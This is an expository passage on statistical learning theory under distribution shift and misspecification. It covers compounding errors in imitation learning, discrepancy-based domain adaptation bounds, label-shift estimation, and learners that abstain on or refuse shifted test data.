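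The tokens in this example do not depend on earlier tokens, so the error grows only because the errors on individual tokens add up. Log loss penalises the rarely wrong model for all 1,000 bad tokens after a rare prompt, even though a sequence that is already useless cannot get much worse. A suitable objective would limit how much any one sequence can add to the total loss.

The ρ-estimator, which Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé developed with others for general statistical problems, compares two models by the ratio of the probabilities they give to a whole sequence, and passes that ratio through a function with values between −1 and 1. It then picks the model that does best in its least favourable comparison, much as DBR does. After a common prompt, the average log of the ratio favours the rarely wrong model by 16.5. After a rare prompt, it favours the slightly wrong one by 1,758. Weighted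 by frequency, these are 16.3 and 17.6, so log loss picks the slightly wrong model. The bounded function gives scores close to 1 or −1 after both kinds of prompt, so the rarely wrong model wins by about 99 to 1 when the scores are weighted by frequency.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the ρ-estimator achieves a constant A for imitation in general, with a statistical error of the same order as in the well-specified case. The training data therefore contain enough information to avoid amplification, but extracting it takes a lot of computation because the ρ-estimator requires solving a minimax problem over products of T ratios. The table lists their results for the ρ-estimator and for methods that need less computation. W is the largest ratio between a true token probability and a model's, and δ is the permitted chance of failure.

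| Method | Approximation factor A | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Order T ln W/δ | Efficient for simple models |
| Log loss on several parts of the data, then a ρ-estimator to choose among the results | Order T ln W | Efficient for simple models |
| ρ-estimator on blocks of K tokens, with only two possible tokens | Order T/K | Polynomial time for fixed K, but rising steeply with K |
| ρ-estimator on whole sequences | Constant | No efficient method known |

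The simple models are autoregressive linear models, which compute each token's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features. If W is infinite because a model assigns zero probability to something that happens, log loss has no finite A. A learner copying a larger model can avoid this if it has access to the larger model's probabilities for each token. Mixing a small share of those probabilities into the learner's own predictions during training replaces ln W with a term of order ln(Tn).

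No method that minimises a sum of separate losses for each token can improve on a factor of order T in general, even with infinite data. This lower bound also covers some interactive methods in which the learner queries the expert. In the problem used to prove it, however, the smallest squared distance in the class is only 2^−T, so even T times that distance is negligible for long sequences. The result therefore rules out a better general guarantee for these methods but does not show that they perform badly in practice.

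Abandoning token-by-token losses would not solve the problem efficiently either. Rohatgi and colleagues assume that learning parities with noise is hard, a standard assumption in cryptography. They show that, roughly speaking, no polynomial-time algorithm for autoregressive linear models can then achieve a factor that grows more slowly than every power of T. This does not rule out a factor such as √T. With two possible tokens and blocks of length T^(1/3), their block method achieves a factor of T^(2/3), but its running time is exponential in roughly T^(2/3).

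Interacting with the environment can provide information that recordings lack. A robot that cannot see everything its human teacher sees will make some mistakes, and the teacher's recordings do not show which ones lead to disaster. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) conclude that the robot has to try out its policy. They give a condition on the policy class under which an efficient local search, guided by such trials, avoids compounding errors.

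With continuous actions, such as steering angles, a small prediction error on the expert's own states may not mean that the learned policy will perform well. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with T no matter how easy the expert's actions are to learn, and that longer demonstrations do not help. The well-specified bound in Hellinger distance is of little use for continuous actions, because two deterministic policies are at the maximum distance even if their actions differ only slightly.

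### Choosing actions with a wrong model

In reinforcement learning, the learner looks for the actions with the highest reward. If its model of the rewards is slightly wrong, it will tend to pick actions whose rewards the model overestimates, so its own choices shift the inputs towards the model's errors.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study this in a bandit, a problem in which the learner tries actions one at a time and sees their rewards. Each action has d known features, and some linear function of them predicts every reward to within κ. For some features, finding an action whose reward is within a small multiple of κ of the best takes a number of trials exponential in d.

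Suppose one action out of a million has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. In about 11,000 dimensions, the actions can have feature vectors of length 1 such that the inner product of any two is between −0.1 and 0.1. A linear function whose coefficients are the winning action's feature vector then predicts 1 for that action and between −0.1 and 0.1 for the others. This function is within 0.1 of every reward, but the learner still needs about half a million trials on average to find the winning action.

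The problem becomes easy if the learner accepts a larger loss. Lattimore and colleagues show that for any loss above 2κ(1 + √(2d)), at most 4d ln ln d + 16 well-chosen trials are enough, however many actions there are. With d = 100 and κ = 0.01, about 630 trials find an action within roughly 0.3 of the best. In ordinary regression without a shift, κ adds only about κ² to the mean squared error, with no factor of d, because regression averages the error over P, while the bandit learner needs accurate predictions for whichever action looks best. A learner may do better if only a few of the features matter, and *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024) develops an algorithm for this case in problems with several steps.

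Amortila and colleagues apply DBR to offline reinforcement learning, where the learner must find a good policy from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards. It fits a value function, which predicts the total future reward of each action in each state. Suppose that no policy considered makes any state and action more than C times as likely as in the record, a condition called concentrability, and that the class can match every value function and its updates to within κ at every state and action. The standard method's guarantee then includes a misspecification term of order κ√C/(1 − γ), where γ < 1 is the weight of a reward one step ahead relative to an immediate one. Adding DBR's filter reduces this term to order κ/(1 − γ), which is a fifth as large when C = 25, apart from constants.

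The improvement depends on which kind of coverage the record provides. Theorists often use a weaker condition that covers more problems. Instead of bounding the density ratio, it bounds how much the functions' prediction errors can grow from the record to a new policy. Results such as those of Lattimore and colleagues imply that, under this condition, no algorithm can avoid a worst-case loss of order κ times the square root of this growth factor. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) proves that in some harder offline learning problems, errors can grow geometrically even when the value functions are exactly linear in the features.

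Requiring the approximation to be close at every state and action is also demanding, since even a good one may fail badly in a few rare states. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces this requirement with a local bound on the error, for the setting where the learner collects its own data.

Amortila and colleagues find a similar division for learners that collect their own data. DBR avoids amplification if a single distribution covers everything the policies under consideration might do, with a bounded density ratio. Under weaker conditions on prediction errors, amplification is unavoidable for any method whose data needs do not grow with the number of states. With finitely many states, a learner can always escape misspecification by estimating each state separately, but it then needs enough data for every state.

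## What can be promised about a new population without any labels from it?

A spam filter trained on someone's work email may do badly on the same person's private email, because many personal messages look like spam to a filter trained only on professional ones. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) give this example in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*. The private messages are plentiful but unlabelled. This problem is called unsupervised domain adaptation, where the learner has labelled examples from P but only inputs from Q. The labels may also follow a different rule under Q, so the guarantees for covariate shift no longer apply automatically.

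### The discrepancy bound

The standard guarantee compares the learned rule with one that does well on both populations. Write D_P(g, h) for the probability that rules g and h disagree on an input from P, and D_Q(g, h) for the same probability under Q. The discrepancy, disc, is the largest difference between D_P(g, h) and D_Q(g, h) over all pairs of rules in H. Let h* be the rule in H with the smallest sum of training error and test error. That sum is the joint error, λ.

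1. If h mislabels a test example, either h* mislabels it too or the two rules disagree on it. So err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h*) + D_Q(h, h*).
2. By the definition of discrepancy, D_Q(h, h*) ≤ D_P(h, h*) + disc.
3. If h and h* disagree on a training example, at least one of them is wrong. So D_P(h, h*) ≤ err_P(h) + err_P(h*).
4. Putting these together gives

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + disc + λ.

Steps 1 and 3 both follow from the triangle inequality. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010) gave the bound in this form in *A theory of learning from different domains*, building on earlier papers. The bound holds for every rule in H and every pair P and Q. For example, if the training error is 0.03, the discrepancy is 0.05 and the joint error is 0.02, the test error is at most 0.10.

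Two thresholds disagree on the interval between them, so for thresholds the discrepancy is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any interval. If P is uniform on [0,1] and Q is uniform on [0.475, 0.525], that difference is 0.95 and the bound is almost useless. The density-ratio bound is much better here because it only multiplies the training error by 20. The discrepancy bound is better when a few test inputs are of a kind never seen in training. If they make up 1 per cent of Q and the rest follow P, the density ratio is infinite but the discrepancy is at most 0.01.

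### Estimating the discrepancy

The discrepancy depends only on inputs, so the learner can estimate it without test labels. It searches for the two rules in H whose rate of disagreement differs most between the training and test inputs. If those rules disagree on 60 per cent of the test inputs and 30 per cent of the training inputs, the estimate is 0.3. This amounts to training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs by whether the two rules disagree on them.

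An earlier bound used the total variation distance, which compares the probabilities that the two distributions assign to every measurable set. Finite samples cannot estimate that distance in general. Two samples from the same continuous distribution have no points in common, so some set contains all of one sample and none of the other, and the samples look maximally different even though the true distance is zero. Considering only the sets on which two hypotheses in H disagree avoids this problem if H has finite VC dimension.

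The bound must still allow for sampling error. With m unlabelled inputs from each population and VC dimension d, the allowance is

4 √((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m).

For thresholds, with 10,000 inputs from each population and δ = 0.05, this is 0.19. For halfspaces with 100 features it is 1.79, which makes the bound useless whatever the data. With a million inputs from each population, it falls to 0.22. Estimating discrepancies can also be computationally intractable even for simple classes, as Stavropoulos notes.

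A richer class can reduce λ because it contains more rules that might suit both populations. But it also provides more sets that separate the two samples, so the discrepancy tends to rise.

### Two versions of the bound

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation: Learning Bounds and Algorithms*, introduced the name "discrepancy distance" and extended the idea to other losses. For zero-one loss, their distance equals the discrepancy above. Their bound requires a loss that is bounded, symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as absolute error does and squared error does not. It also replaces h* with two rules, the best in H for training, h_P, and the best for the test, h_Q:

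err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h_Q) + D_P(h, h_P) + D_P(h_P, h_Q) + disc.

The bound of Mansour and colleagues is tighter than that of Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues when the class is misspecified but the distribution hasn't shifted. Suppose P = Q, opt is 0.1 and the learner has found the best rule. Then λ is 0.2, because it includes the same error twice. The bound of Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues is therefore 0.3, while that of Mansour and colleagues is 0.1, which is the true error.

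In other cases the bound with two best rules is worse than the bound with λ. Suppose there are two kinds of input, A and B. B makes up half of the training inputs and 1 per cent of the test inputs. A is always labelled 1, while B is labelled 1 in training and 0 in the test. H contains the rules "always 1" and "1 for A, 0 for B". The learner picks "always 1", which has a test error of 0.01. The discrepancy is 0.49, so the bound with λ gives 0.50 and the bound with two best rules gives 0.99.

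A more recent form, which Stavropoulos uses, keeps λ but measures a smaller discrepancy. It counts only disagreements with the learned rule that are more common in the test than in training. The three-step proof still works because step 2 requires only this smaller discrepancy. In the example with kinds A and B, the discrepancy is 0 and the bound is 0.01, which equals the true error.

### Why λ cannot be estimated

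The joint error λ depends on the test labels, which the learner does not have. Suppose P and Q have the same inputs but opposite labels. The discrepancy is 0. Any rule is wrong in the test wherever it was right in training, and right wherever it was wrong, so its training and test errors add up to 1, and λ is 1. A rule with no training error gets every test example wrong. The learner would have received the same data if the labels had stayed the same, in which case λ could have been 0.

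A small λ means that one rule in H does well on both populations. This is an assumption about the problem, and justifying it requires knowledge of how the labels arise. For instance, the spam filter's owner might argue that a message asking for bank details is spam in any inbox.

### Which assumptions are enough?

The learner above uses test inputs only to calculate the bound. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues asked whether a learner that also used those inputs to choose its rule could do without a small discrepancy or a small λ. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, small discrepancy and small λ.

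A small discrepancy and a small λ are together enough for ERM to have a small test error. With enough data, its training error is at most λ + ε, so its test error is at most 2λ + disc + ε. Assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition. Ben David, Lu and colleagues proved that, for broad families of classes, if a learner can assume only covariate shift and one of these two conditions, then for any learner and any sample size there is a problem on which its test error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

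Their example of covariate shift with a small discrepancy uses thresholds and 1,000 training points that alternate with 1,000 test points along a line, starting with a test point. All training points have label 0 and all test points have label 1.

- **Covariate shift holds.** No input occurs in both populations, so no input changes its label.
- **The discrepancy is 0.001.** Any interval contains almost equal numbers of training and test points, differing by one at most.
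- **The joint error is 0.999.** A threshold that labels more test points 1 also labels about as many training points 1, so it loses in one population what it gains in the other.

No learner can avoid this, because the test labels could equally well all have been 0. The learner would see the same data in both cases, so if its rule had error e in one, it would have error 1 − e in the other. At least one of these errors is 1/2 or more, even though H contains a perfect rule for the test points in each case. Ben David, Lu and colleagues add that the example still works when the populations share inputs, since giving every point a tiny probability in both changes little.

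A simpler case shows why covariate shift with a small λ is not enough. Suppose every training input is 0.1, with label 1, and every test input is 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 labels the test inputs 0 and a threshold of 0.7 labels them 1. Both fit the training data, and one of them labels the test inputs correctly, so λ is 0 whichever label is correct. But we can't tell from the data which threshold to choose. The discrepancy is 1 because the two thresholds agree on every training input and disagree on every test input.

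### Lowering the discrepancy can raise λ

Reweighting the training examples until the two sets of inputs look alike is a gamble, because it reduces the discrepancy, which can be measured without test labels, but ignores λ, which cannot. The two tasks of Ben David, Lu and colleagues mentioned earlier, which look identical in the training data, illustrate the risk. Suppose training inputs are uniform on [0,1], with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 elsewhere, and test inputs are uniform on [0.95, 1]. Unweighted ERM over thresholds chooses 0.85, which labels every test input 0. Reweighting removes all training inputs below 0.95, and ERM then labels every test input 1, so whether reweighting helps depends on the unseen test labels.

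Reweighting cuts the test error from 1 to 0 if the labels have not changed, but raises it from 0 to 1 if the labels of points between 0.95 and 1 have changed to 0. In the second case, the sum of training error and discrepancy falls from 1 to 0, while λ rises from 0.05 to 1. A learner can estimate training error and discrepancy but not λ, so it would wrongly conclude that the reweighting had fully succeeded.

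Learning new features can do the same damage. Many methods train a neural network to find features that have the same distribution in both populations and give a small training error. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019) shows by counterexample that these two properties don't guarantee a small test error. In a similar example, training inputs are uniform on [0,1], with label 1 below 0.5, and test inputs are uniform on [2,3], with label 1 above 2.5. Subtracting 2 from the test inputs makes the two distributions identical, but a rule that is perfect on the training data is then wrong on every test input. Before the subtraction, the rule "1 if x is below 0.5 or above 2.5" was right on both populations, but it can't be recovered from the new feature, which no longer distinguishes training inputs from test inputs.

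### How many examples adaptation can take

The discrepancy and λ also shed light on Ben-David and Urner's example with the rules "always 0" and "always 1", in which the test inputs are the half of N possible inputs that share one label. The discrepancy is 0, because the two rules disagree on every input in both populations, but λ is 1/2. To reach a test error of ε with probability 1 − δ, the labelled and unlabelled samples together must contain at least

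√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N)

examples. With 40 yes-or-no features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 877,000. A single labelled test example would have settled the matter.

Unlabelled test inputs can also help a lot. For example, the points −1, 0 and 1 on a line might have labels 1, 0 and 1 and be equally common in training. In the test, half of the inputs are 0 and the rest are either all −1 or all 1. No halfspace is right on all three points, but one is right on −1 and 0, and another is right on 0 and 1. A learner that must output a halfspace and ignores the test inputs can only guess between them, and a wrong guess gives an error of 1/2. Ten unlabelled test inputs would almost certainly include a −1 or a 1, which would identify the right halfspace.

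Ben-David and Urner turn this idea into a general method that divides the input space into small boxes, discards every training example whose box contains no test input, and runs ERM on the rest. The guarantee requires covariate shift, a weight ratio of at least 1/2 on the relevant sets, and a margin around the test inputs within which labels do not change. H must also contain a rule that is perfect on the test with the same margin. That rule is then right on the remaining training examples, even if it is wrong on many of the discarded ones.

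The number of labelled examples needed depends on the VC dimension in the usual way. The number of unlabelled test inputs needed grows with the number of boxes. For a margin of 0.1, there are 225 boxes with two features and about 10^15 with ten.

### Bounds based on optimal transport

In practice, the discrepancy bound is often vacuous and cannot be checked. With two labels, an error bound above 1/2 guarantees nothing better than random guessing, and the discrepancy or the sampling allowance alone can exceed 1/2. Even when the terms that can be estimated are small, the bound guarantees little if λ is unknown.

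Some later bounds replace λ with a direct measure of concept shift, the average difference between the training and test labels of the same input. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this average is undefined if some test inputs never occur in training, because those inputs have no training label. They instead use optimal transport to pair training inputs with test inputs so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, then compare the labels within each pair.

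Suppose a classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1, its loss is absolute error, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance.

1. Within a pair, the loss on the test example exceeds the loss on the training example by at most L times the distance between the inputs, plus the difference between the labels.
2. Averaging over all pairs gives

test loss ≤ training loss + L × (average distance) + (average label difference).

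If L is 2, paired inputs are 0.05 apart on average, and 3 per cent of pairs have different labels, then the test loss is at most 0.13 higher than the training loss. The bound does not depend on any hypothesis class. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) develop the theory further around a single definition of concept shift. Both versions add a small penalty to the distance so that the best pairing is unique. Without the penalty, several pairings might tie for the shortest distance but differ in how much their labels disagree.

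Estimating these bounds requires labels from the test population, because the last term compares training labels with test labels. When the inputs are identical and the labels are reversed, the average distance is 0 and the average label difference is 1, but only the distance can be estimated from unlabelled data. With 1,000 labelled test examples, one could instead measure a fixed rule's error directly, to within about 4 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The transport bound is therefore more useful for finding out whether the inputs or the labels have shifted than for predicting test error.

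The bounds also assume that the score and the loss change gradually. A threshold rule jumps from 1 to 0 at a single point, so it has no finite L. If the score is steep, L is large, and even a small shift in the inputs makes the bound vacuous.

Stavropoulos improves the classical bound differently, with a training objective called shift multiaccuracy that removes the training-error term but not λ.

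### When unlabelled inputs are enough

Under label shift, unlabelled test inputs can show how the proportions of the labels have changed. The distribution of inputs given the label stays the same, so a classifier's hit rate (the share of positives it flags) and false-alarm rate (the share of negatives it flags) are the same in the new population. Only the share of positives, π, is unknown.

Suppose a medical test has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, both measured on labelled training data, and flags 48 per cent of the new patients. Then

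0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.48,

so π = (0.48 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.4. Forty per cent of the new patients have the disease, although nobody has diagnosed any of them.

The learner can use the estimate to correct its predictions. If 10 per cent of the training patients had the disease, a flagged patient in that population had it with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or one third. In the new population, the probability is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or three quarters. The learner can also retrain the classifier by weighting each training example by the ratio of its label's new frequency to its old one, which is 4 for positives and 2/3 for negatives. With more than two labels, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations, one for each label the classifier can predict. The system has a unique solution if no label's pattern of predictions is a linear combination of the other labels' patterns.

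The classifier need not be accurate, but its hit rate and false-alarm rate must differ. With 10,000 new patients, the flagged share has a standard error of about 0.005. Dividing this by the difference between the two rates, 0.9 − 0.2, gives a standard error of 0.007 for the estimate of π, ignoring any error in the rates themselves. If the rates were 0.55 and 0.45, the standard error of the estimate would be 0.05.

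All this depends on the label shift assumption. Sampling error aside, a flagged share below 20 per cent or above 90 per cent would refute it, because no value of π could produce such a share. But the test would also flag 48 per cent of people if the disease were no more common than before and the false-alarm rate had risen to 0.43, perhaps because another illness with similar symptoms was going around.

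## Can a learner tell when its guarantee no longer holds?

A learner that must predict on every test input cannot guarantee low error under arbitrary covariate shift, even if H contains the right rule, as the alternating points of Ben David, Lu and colleagues show. A learner that may decline to predict can still have a guarantee for the predictions it makes. It can abstain on individual inputs, or examine the test inputs together and refuse the whole set. Both approaches need unlabelled test inputs, and neither assumes a limit on how far those inputs have shifted.

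### Abstaining on single inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantees of this kind for every class H of finite VC dimension. The learner outputs a rule h and a set of inputs on which it will use h, and it abstains on all others. The true rule f belongs to H and stays the same between training and testing, but the test inputs can be anything. For example, a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 may be given scans from patients with COVID-19.

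The guarantee limits both the test error, which is the probability that the learner makes a wrong prediction on an input from Q, and the rejection rate, which is the probability that it abstains on an input from P. In general, no guarantee can usefully limit abstentions on inputs from Q, because the learner may have to abstain on every test input if they are all of a new kind.

The algorithm, Rejectron, takes n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs.

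1. Use ERM to choose a rule h that fits every training example.
2. Among the rules in H that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still accepted.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, abstain from now on wherever they disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on all remaining inputs.

Ordinary ERM can carry out step 2 on an artificial data set that contains each training input n + 1 times with the label h gives it, and each accepted test input once with the opposite label. Disagreeing with h on one training input then adds more errors than all the accepted test inputs together could.

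In the threshold example, suppose the true threshold is 0.5, no training input falls between 0.496 and 0.503, and ERM picks 0.499. An adversary can put every test input at 0.4995, where h is always wrong. But the threshold 0.503 fits the training data equally well and disagrees with h on every test input, so the learner abstains between 0.499 and 0.503. It makes no mistakes, and if P is uniform, it rejects only 0.4 per cent of inputs drawn from P.

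The proof for a general class has three steps.

1. The true rule f agrees with h on every training input, so it is always a candidate in step 2. When the algorithm stops, f therefore disagrees with h on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs that are still accepted, and those are the only mistakes.
2. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.
3. The learner never abstains on a training input, because every candidate agrees with h there. A region defined by at most 1/ε rules from H that contains none of n training inputs has, with high probability, a probability under P of order d/(εn) at most, ignoring logarithms.

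A smaller ε therefore means fewer errors but more abstentions. Balancing the two gives a test error of at most 2ε* and a rejection rate of at most ε*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For thresholds, with a million training examples, a million test inputs and δ = 0.05, the guarantee limits error to 2.2 per cent and rejection to 1.1 per cent. For halfspaces with 100 features, the limits are about 22 and 11 per cent. Without a shift, the error would shrink roughly as d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower √(d/n) rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited test inputs.

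The guarantee is also weaker than it may look, because test error counts wrong predictions as a share of all test inputs, including those on which the learner abstains. If the learner predicts on only a tenth of the test inputs, a test error of 2.2 per cent allows 22 per cent of its predictions to be wrong. Similarity between P and Q limits how often the learner abstains on the test set, since the probability of abstaining under Q exceeds the rejection rate by at most the total variation distance between P and Q.

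### Why the learner needs the test inputs

A learner needs the option to abstain because, if its training inputs all lie at one point, it could otherwise only guess elsewhere. Its need for test inputs is less obvious. Thresholds don't illustrate this need, because all the thresholds that fit the data agree outside a single gap, and a learner could abstain on that whole gap without looking at any test input.

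Intervals are different because seeing the test inputs helps a learner decide where to abstain. Suppose seeds sprout only within some unknown interval of soil dryness, and none of 1,000 training seeds sprouted. The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs. A learner that has not seen the test inputs must abstain in every gap, which is nearly everywhere, or risk that all the test inputs fall in the one gap where it is wrong. A learner that has seen them can abstain only in gaps that contain many test inputs and predict "will not sprout" elsewhere. Since the interval fits in just one gap, this learner errs on at most the few test inputs there.

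Goldwasser and colleagues tested classifiers that can abstain, using handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they took an example that a classifier got wrong, made 3,000 nearly identical copies and added them to the test set. SelectiveNet, a neural network that can abstain but does not use test inputs, was wrong on the copies. A simplified version of their own method, which trains a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, had both a low error rate and a low rejection rate.

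### Abstaining with a wrong model

If the best rule errs on a fraction η of both the training and test populations, no learner can guarantee that its test error and rejection rate are both below √(η/8), however much data it has. For example, if the best rule is wrong on 2 per cent of inputs, at least one of the two rates can be as high as 5 per cent.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give a bound that shows the trade-off. Let h* be the rule with the smallest joint error λ, and split λ into its training error λ_P and its test error λ_Q. A learner that abstains on at most a fraction r of training inputs can achieve a test error of at most

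λ_Q + (λ_P + opt)/r + ε.

When λ_P, λ_Q and opt are all 0.01, the bound is 21 per cent at a rejection rate of 10 per cent and 11 per cent at a rejection rate of 20 per cent. Dividing by the rejection rate r resembles misspecification amplification in regression, where a density ratio multiplies the model's error.

Their algorithm is efficient for some classes if the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. Separately for the inputs that h labels 1 and 0, it looks for low-degree polynomials whose average is much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs. It then discards the inputs on which such a polynomial is large. Rejectron does not need this assumption about the distribution, but it relies on ERM, which is intractable for many classes.

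### Accepting or refusing the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner refuse an entire test set. When the right rule is in H, the learner must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- **Soundness:** if it accepts, its rule has err_Q(h) ≤ ε.
- **Completeness:** if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

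A learner could satisfy soundness by always refusing, or completeness by never refusing. Testing whether Q equals P would satisfy both, but generally requires exponentially many examples in the number of features. The learner can use fewer examples because it only has to detect shifts that could matter for H.

For the threshold with a gap between 0.496 and 0.503, the learner can count the test inputs that fall in the gap. If the test inputs are uniform on [0.49, 0.51], about 35 per cent of them do, and the learner refuses. If they are uniform on [0.1, 0.15], none do, and the learner rightly accepts despite the obvious shift.

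### The moment-matching test

With many features, the learner can compare moments, which are averages of products of features. Suppose a feature has a standard Gaussian distribution in the training population and is −1 or 1 with equal probability in the test population. Its mean is 0 and its average square is 1 in both, but its average fourth power is 3 in training and 1 in the test population. A learner that compares only the first three moments would miss this shift.

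The learner uses the test inputs to estimate every moment up to some degree, and refuses to predict if any estimate differs noticeably from the moment's value under P. Otherwise it fits a polynomial p of degree k to the training labels, coded as −1 and +1, and predicts the sign of p. In this case, p provably fits the test labels too.

1. The squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree 2k. Its average depends only on moments up to degree 2k, so if these match, two polynomials that are close under P are also close under Q.
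2. The true rule f is not a polynomial. But suppose two polynomials of degree k sandwich it, one never above f and the other never below it, with a small average squared gap between them under P. By step 1, the gap is also small under Q.
3. The lower polynomial is therefore close to f under both distributions. Since p is close to f under P, it is close to the lower polynomial there, hence also under Q. So p is close to f under Q.

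The sandwich must hold at every input, so it rules out a poor approximation of f in regions that are rare under P but common under Q. An ordinary polynomial approximation would not be enough, because it could be poor in those regions.

With d features, there are on the order of d^k moments of degree up to k. For 100 features and k = 4, there are about 4.6 million.

### Running times for halfspaces

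For halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, moment matching alone takes time d^Õ(1/ε²), where Õ omits logarithmic factors. Klivans and colleagues reduce this to d^O(log(1/ε)) when some halfspace labels the data correctly, by treating two cases separately.

If the training sample contains both labels, the learner can locate the boundary precisely, and it then checks that few test inputs fall where the remaining candidate boundaries give different labels. If all training labels are the same, the boundary may be so far from the centre that the learner can't infer even its direction from the data. For example, a boundary four standard deviations away cuts off only about 0.003 per cent of training inputs. The learner then predicts the same label everywhere and uses moments up to a degree of order log(1/ε) to check that few test inputs lie far out in any direction.

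Without a shift, statistical-query algorithms need an exponent of order 1/ε² to learn halfspaces agnostically. Handling an arbitrary shift in the inputs with a correct model can therefore be easier than handling a wrong model with no shift. The reverse is true for convex sets with Gaussian training inputs, where any sound and complete learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples when d is large, even if the right set is in the class. Ordinary agnostic learning takes only about 2^√d time, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε in the exponent.

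All these algorithms assume that the training distribution has a convenient form. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that some such assumption is probably necessary. If the training distribution is arbitrary, an efficient learner that refuses whole test sets can be turned into an efficient learner that abstains on single inputs. Each refusal gives a weak way to distinguish test inputs from training inputs, and repeating the procedure on parts of the input space strengthens it until the learner can identify which inputs to abstain on. Earlier work had found that abstaining on single inputs is computationally hard even for halfspaces, so refusing whole test sets is hard too. For halfspaces, the problem is no longer hard if, before receiving the test set, the learner can query the labels of inputs it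 chooses.

Completeness also has a practical weakness. It requires a learner to accept only when the inputs have not shifted, so a learner that refuses after a tiny, harmless shift still satisfies it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extend their method to tolerant learners, which must also accept when the total variation distance between P and Q is small.

### Shift multiaccuracy

When no rule in H is perfectly accurate, soundness can no longer require an error of at most ε. The original moment-matching theorem bounds the error by 32λ + ε, and later work reduced this to λ + opt + ε. Without distribution shift, λ equals 2·opt, so the later bound becomes 3·opt + ε, whereas an agnostic learner guarantees opt + ε.

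Stavropoulos removes the opt term by changing what the learner aims for in training. The shift multiaccuracy error of a rule h is

SMA(h) = the largest value of D_Q(h, f) − err_P(f) over all f in H,

where D_Q(h, f) is the probability that h and f disagree on a test input. If SMA(h) is at most ε, h disagrees with each rule in H on the test inputs hardly more often than that rule errs in training. The definition uses no test labels, so the learner can estimate it. It leads to two inequalities:

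err_Q(h) ≤ SMA(h) + λ,

SMA(h) ≤ MA(h) + disc.

MA(h), the ordinary multiaccuracy error, is SMA(h) with P in place of Q, and disc is the discrepancy measured only against h. The proof of the first inequality starts like that of the discrepancy bound, with err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h*) + D_Q(h, h*). By the definition of SMA(h), D_Q(h, h*) ≤ err_P(h*) + SMA(h), and err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*) = λ. The second inequality holds because moving from P to Q raises h's rate of disagreement with any rule in H by at most disc.

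Therefore, if a learner makes MA(h) at most ε, then err_Q(h) ≤ λ + disc + ε. The older proof bounds the disagreement between h and h* under P by the sum of their training errors, and h's training error is about opt. With multiaccuracy, the disagreement is at most h*'s training error plus ε.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) does not generally minimise multiaccuracy error, the largest gap between a predictor's rate of disagreement with a hypothesis in H and that hypothesis's error rate. Suppose H contains only "always 0" and "always 1", and 90 per cent of training labels are 1. ERM picks "always 1", which disagrees with "always 0" on every input, although "always 0" is wrong on only 90 per cent. Its multiaccuracy error is therefore 0.1, the same as opt, the lowest error rate in H. A randomised rule that predicts 1 with probability 0.9 disagrees with "always 0" 90 per cent of the time and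 with "always 1" 10 per cent of the time. These rates match the two hypotheses' error rates, so the rule's multiaccuracy error is 0.

A rule with a better guarantee does not always predict better. If nothing shifts, the randomised rule errs on 18 per cent of inputs, while ERM's rule, "always 1", errs on 10 per cent. The randomised rule does better when the labels have changed. If every test label is 0, λ is 0.9, and the randomised rule errs on 90 per cent of inputs while "always 1" errs on all of them. Stavropoulos proves that SMA(h) is the largest amount by which h's test error can exceed λ over all possible test labels. Because this is a worst-case measure, someone who expects the labels to stay the same may reasonably prefer ERM.

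Stavropoulos turns this into a learner that accepts or refuses. The learner first runs an agnostic learner repeatedly to build a randomised rule with a small multiaccuracy error. It then multiplies the rule's predictions by products of features, and refuses if the training and test averages differ noticeably. The running time for halfspaces is unchanged, but the new target allows a stronger lower bound, because any method that achieves multiaccuracy ε also yields an agnostic learner with excess error of order √ε. The table gives the results for Gaussian training inputs. The lower bounds are for statistical-query algorithms, and the logarithmic one, from *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024), also requires d to be at most polynomial in 1/ε.

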